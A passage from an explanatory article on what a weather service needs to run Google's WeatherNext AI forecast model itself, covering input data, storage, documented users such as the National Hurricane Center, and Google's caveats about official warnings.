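The download does not include live starting data. For each run, a weather service would need two recent ECMWF analyses, six hours apart, with every required variable on the correct grid. The variables for WeatherNext 2 include winds at 100 metres, which Google's published sample data lacks. The developer who adapted Google's released weights therefore had to check the software with WeatherNext Cyclones, which does not need those winds.

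The service would also have to check how well the model works with the analyses ECMWF has produced since its May 2026 upgrade. Retraining the networks would take far more computing power than most small services have.

Storing the results would be another problem. The full output of a 64-member forecast contains about 343 billion numbers, or about 1.4 terabytes uncompressed at four bytes each. Four runs a day would produce about 5.5 terabytes. A service that kept only the data for a region covering 1% of the globe would need about 14 gigabytes per run.

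Forecasters would still need local observations to check the results and correct the model's regular errors. For cyclones, they would also need the current position of each storm and Google's tracker, which is in the original release but not in the Transformers version.

Many services would find Google's ready-made forecasts easier to use than the model itself. Running the model makes more sense for a service that wants more ensemble members, needs to share the forecasts freely, or cannot risk losing access to Google's data.

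### Documented users

The US National Hurricane Center is the best-documented outside user of Google's AI forecasts. Outside hurricane forecasting, most documented users are researchers testing the model, including the group from INRIA and the insurer AXA that used Google's archive to study storms. AXA's involvement shows that it is interested in the forecasts, but not that it uses them to set prices or manage risk.

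Other developers have made the forecasts easier to use. Open-Meteo redistributes them, and *Global Weather Forecast Time Lapses with geeViz* (Housman, 2026) shows how to map them alongside US and European forecasts with a free software toolkit.

There is less evidence of routine use by other weather agencies. Researchers from the UK Met Office helped write the *Nature* paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, but this does not show that the agency's forecasters rely on the model. Creative Collaboration reports that in December 2025 NOAA announced three AI models that combine Google DeepMind's tools with NOAA's own data, but it does not identify WeatherNext 2 as one of those tools.

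Google often presents wind and solar power as uses for its forecasts, and in its November 2025 announcement it gave a wind farm's output as an example. It did not name an energy company using WeatherNext 2 in that announcement or in the one for the open release.

### Official warnings

Google tells users never to rely on WeatherNext as their only source of information when life or property is at risk. It refers them to national weather services and local emergency authorities for official warnings.

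A forecast can give the right temperature without warning people of dangerous weather. In the article that Creative Collaboration republished, a writer for the technology site *Android Police* described asking a Google Home device for the weather in Chicago during a cold spell. The device gave a temperature of −3 °F (−19 °C) but mentioned the wind chill, −19 °F (−28 °C), only when the writer asked. It showed no warning, although the US National Weather Service had issued a cold-weather alert.
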